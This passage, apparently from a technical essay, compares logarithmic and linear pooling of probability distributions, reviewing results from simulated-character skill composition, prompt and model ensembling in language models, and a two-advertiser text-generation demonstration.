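*MCP* (Peng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest differences. The researchers trained simulated characters to walk and turn by imitating recorded or animated movements. Each character learned eight basic skills, and a separate network learned how to weight them. The researchers then froze the skills and trained a new weighting network for each task. They compared a weighted product of the skills with a mixture, which uses one randomly chosen skill at each moment. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over three training runs.

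| Task | Character | Mixture | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in a given direction | Biped | 0.918 | 0.976 |
| | Humanoid | 0.857 | 0.970 |
| | T-Rex | 0.672 | 0.932 |
| Carry a box | Biped | 0.013 | 0.575 |
| Dribble a ball | Biped | 0.073 | 0.782 |
| | Humanoid | 0.043 | 0.805 |
| | T-Rex | 0.070 | 0.781 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to the product's ability to use several skills at once. Each skill gives a normal distribution for each joint's movement, and in a product, the skill with the smaller variance has more influence over that joint. Suppose skill 1 has a variance of 0.01 for the leg and 1 for the arm, and skill 2 has the reverse. With equal weights, the product's mean for the leg is 99% skill 1's, and its mean for the arm is 99% skill 2's. A mixture has to take both movements from the same skill. Similarly, if one person cares about a reply's length and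 another about its tone, a logarithmic pool could largely satisfy both.

However, this product is quite far from a logarithmic pool with fixed weights. The weights change with the situation and the goal, and training chooses them to maximise reward. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, but they don't have to sum to one. If $W$ is their sum, then

$$\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i}=\left(\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i/W}\right)^{W}.$$

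The product is therefore a logarithmic pool raised to the power $W$, where $W$ can be anything up to 8. For normal distributions, raising the pool to this power leaves the average action unchanged and divides the variance by $W$. The network can thus learn when to act precisely, and the mixture has no equivalent control.

The two methods also used different skills, because each set learned to work under its own rule. Another baseline from Peng and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. It also used one skill at a time, but it trained the skills separately and kept each one active for about a second. It scored 0.546 at dribbling with the biped, while the mixture scored 0.073, so using one skill at a time can't be the whole reason the mixture failed. But it did no better than the mixture on the box-carrying task.

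### Language models answering questions

Chan and colleagues ran the most thorough recent comparison. They gave a language model two different prompts for the same task and pooled the resulting distributions over whole answers with equal weights. They did this for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and sampled 100 questions per task. The table gives the percentage of probability on correct answers, with the logarithmic pool first:

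| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 41.2 / 37.5 | 15.8 / 9.6 | 28.5 / 27.3 |
| Writing database queries | 41.9 / 39.3 | 56.2 / 52.4 | 35.7 / 33.6 |
| Writing structured data | 88.9 / 86.9 | 95.5 / 95.5 | 87.1 / 86.1 |
| School mathematics | 78.1 / 73.4 | 77.2 / 75.0 | 33.1 / 3.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 54.5 / 49.7 | 72.8 / 71.9 | 75.3 / 74.2 |

The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool in 14 of the 15 cases and tied in the other, with a median lead of 2.2 points. It beat the better of the two prompts in eight cases. Taking the minimum probability instead of the geometric mean beat the logarithmic pool in 11 cases, while taking the maximum never beat the linear pool.

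The linear pool was bound to do fairly badly on this measure because it picks one of two prompts at random, so its expected accuracy is the average of theirs and can never exceed that of the better one. We can also use this average to check the measured scores, which rely on approximate sampling. Phi's two prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3% on school mathematics, so an exact linear pool should score about 10.4%, well above the 3.9% that Chan and colleagues measured. If we replace all the measured linear scores with these averages, the logarithmic pool still leads in 14 cases and ties in one, but its lead on Phi's mathematics shrinks from 29 points to 23.

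The reason for the lead follows from the definitions. Because the logarithmic pool divides each geometric mean by the overlap $Z$, it gives an answer more probability than the linear pool does exactly when

$$\frac{\text{geometric mean}}{\text{arithmetic mean}}>Z.$$

The ratio on the left measures how closely the prompts agree about that answer, and $Z$ measures how closely they agree overall. Suppose each prompt gives the right answer 40% of the time, but they tend to make different mistakes, so their distributions of wrong answers have an overlap of only 0.5. The geometric mean is then 0.4 for the right answer, and the geometric means for the wrong answers sum to 0.3. After normalization, the logarithmic pool is right 57% of the time, while the linear pool is right 40% of the time. Chan and colleagues likewise found that pooling helped most on questions where both prompts did moderately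 well.

The linear pool does better, however, when the right answer is likely under only one prompt. Suppose its probability is 0.90 under one prompt and 0.01 under the other, and the wrong answers share the rest in the same proportions under both. The linear pool then gives the right answer a probability of about 0.46, and the logarithmic pool gives it about 0.23.

This may be why each rule did better on two of the five tasks in *Information from coincidences* (2026). The paper gave GPT-2 three paraphrased prompts for each question, pooled the predictions with equal weights under each rule, and used log loss to score the probability given to the first token of the right answer. The logarithmic pool did better on the colours of things and chemical symbols, and the linear pool did better on capital cities and arithmetic. The fifth task, about the largest planet, had only 20 questions and was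 inconclusive.

### Did the comparisons match sharpness?

Chan and colleagues used the same sampling temperature for both pools, but this doesn't make the pools equally sharp. A sharper distribution scores higher when its most likely answer is usually right. A fairer test would tune an exponent for each pool, or compare the logarithmic pool with a single prompt at a lower temperature. Their results include neither, so we can't tell how much of the logarithmic pool's lead comes from sharpness alone.

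The gap between the two rules also depends on how the system samples. On Phi's word-sorting task, the logarithmic pool led by only 0.2 points when Chan and colleagues pooled one token at a time. Most of its advantage there appeared only when they pooled whole answers.

Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, avoid the problem of overall sharpness because their system always picks the most likely token, and raising a pool to a power doesn't change which token that is. They combined InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose tokenizers split words differently. Their system pools the models only where the tokens line up and the models don't clearly agree. In this experiment they normally averaged the probabilities, but also tried the geometric mean wherever no token's average probability reached one half.

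| | General knowledge | Mathematics (MATH500) | School mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean throughout | 77.53 | 76.6 | 91.66 | 81.93 |
| Geometric mean where the average is flat | 78.31 | 77.6 | 92.27 | 82.73 |

The gain is 0.8 points on average, and the one-point gain on MATH500 is five problems out of 500. We should expect a small difference, because in the main runs with these two models the system pooled only about 4% to 13% of tokens, depending on the task, and the geometric mean replaced the average at only some of those. Also, with two equally weighted models, the two pools can rank different tokens first only if at least three tokens are possible.

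Yun and colleagues also tried to fix flat averages another way, by adding the probabilities of longer tokens to a shorter token that they start with. This raised the average score to 82.42, a gain more than half as large as the geometric mean's. Some of the geometric mean's benefit may therefore come from handling words that the models split differently, a problem that doesn't arise when people's policies come from the same base model.

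### Two advertisers with different aims

Dütting and colleagues' demonstration with two advertisers comes closest to a conflict between parties who want different things. The researchers used a version of Google's Bard that let them read its token probabilities. One prompt asked for an advertisement for Alpha Airlines, the other asked for one for Beta Resort, and both asked for writing that combines two advertisements naturally. They then pooled the two next-token distributions using seven intermediate weights.

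The linear pool mentioned both businesses at six of the seven weights, from 0.75 on the airline down to 0.4. The logarithmic pool, although it favours compromise, did so only at 0.5 and 0.45, and otherwise advertised one business alone. The linear pool held a new lottery for every token. With a single lottery for each advertisement, it would probably have produced far fewer joint ones, because each model on its own advertised a single business.

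The logarithmic pool did better with the rival hotels. It produced "Gamma Hotel" at every weight down to 0.5 and "Beta Resort" at every weight from 0.45 down. The linear pool mixed the names, producing "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel" at 0.5 and 0.45, then "Gamma Hotel" again at 0.4.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the models' probabilities, so it typically switches suddenly between rival options as the weights change. If two models each make their own brand a million times as likely as the other, and the first model has a weight of 0.6, the first brand is advertised 60% of the time under the linear pool and 94% under the logarithmic pool.

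Dütting and colleagues show one text for each rule and weight. A second sample could have looked different, especially under the linear pool, so the demonstration shows what each rule can produce but not how often. No advertiser or reader scored the texts, so the demonstration also doesn't show which result the advertisers would prefer.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare the two rules using policies fitted to people with conflicting preferences. Hunt and colleagues tested conflicting goals in simulated robots, but they compared simple multiplication with a corrected version and did not include a linear pool.

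Measuring accuracy can't replace such a test. In the example with two prompts, the logarithmic pool raised the probability of the right answer from 40% to 57% by removing answers on which the prompts differed. Applied to two people's policies, the same calculation would remove replies that only one of them wanted. To find out whether that is an improvement, researchers would have to ask both people to rate the replies from each pool, and report the less satisfied person's ratings as well as the average. They would also need to match the pools' sharpness and test pooling over both whole replies and single tokens, since differences in either could change which rule does better.
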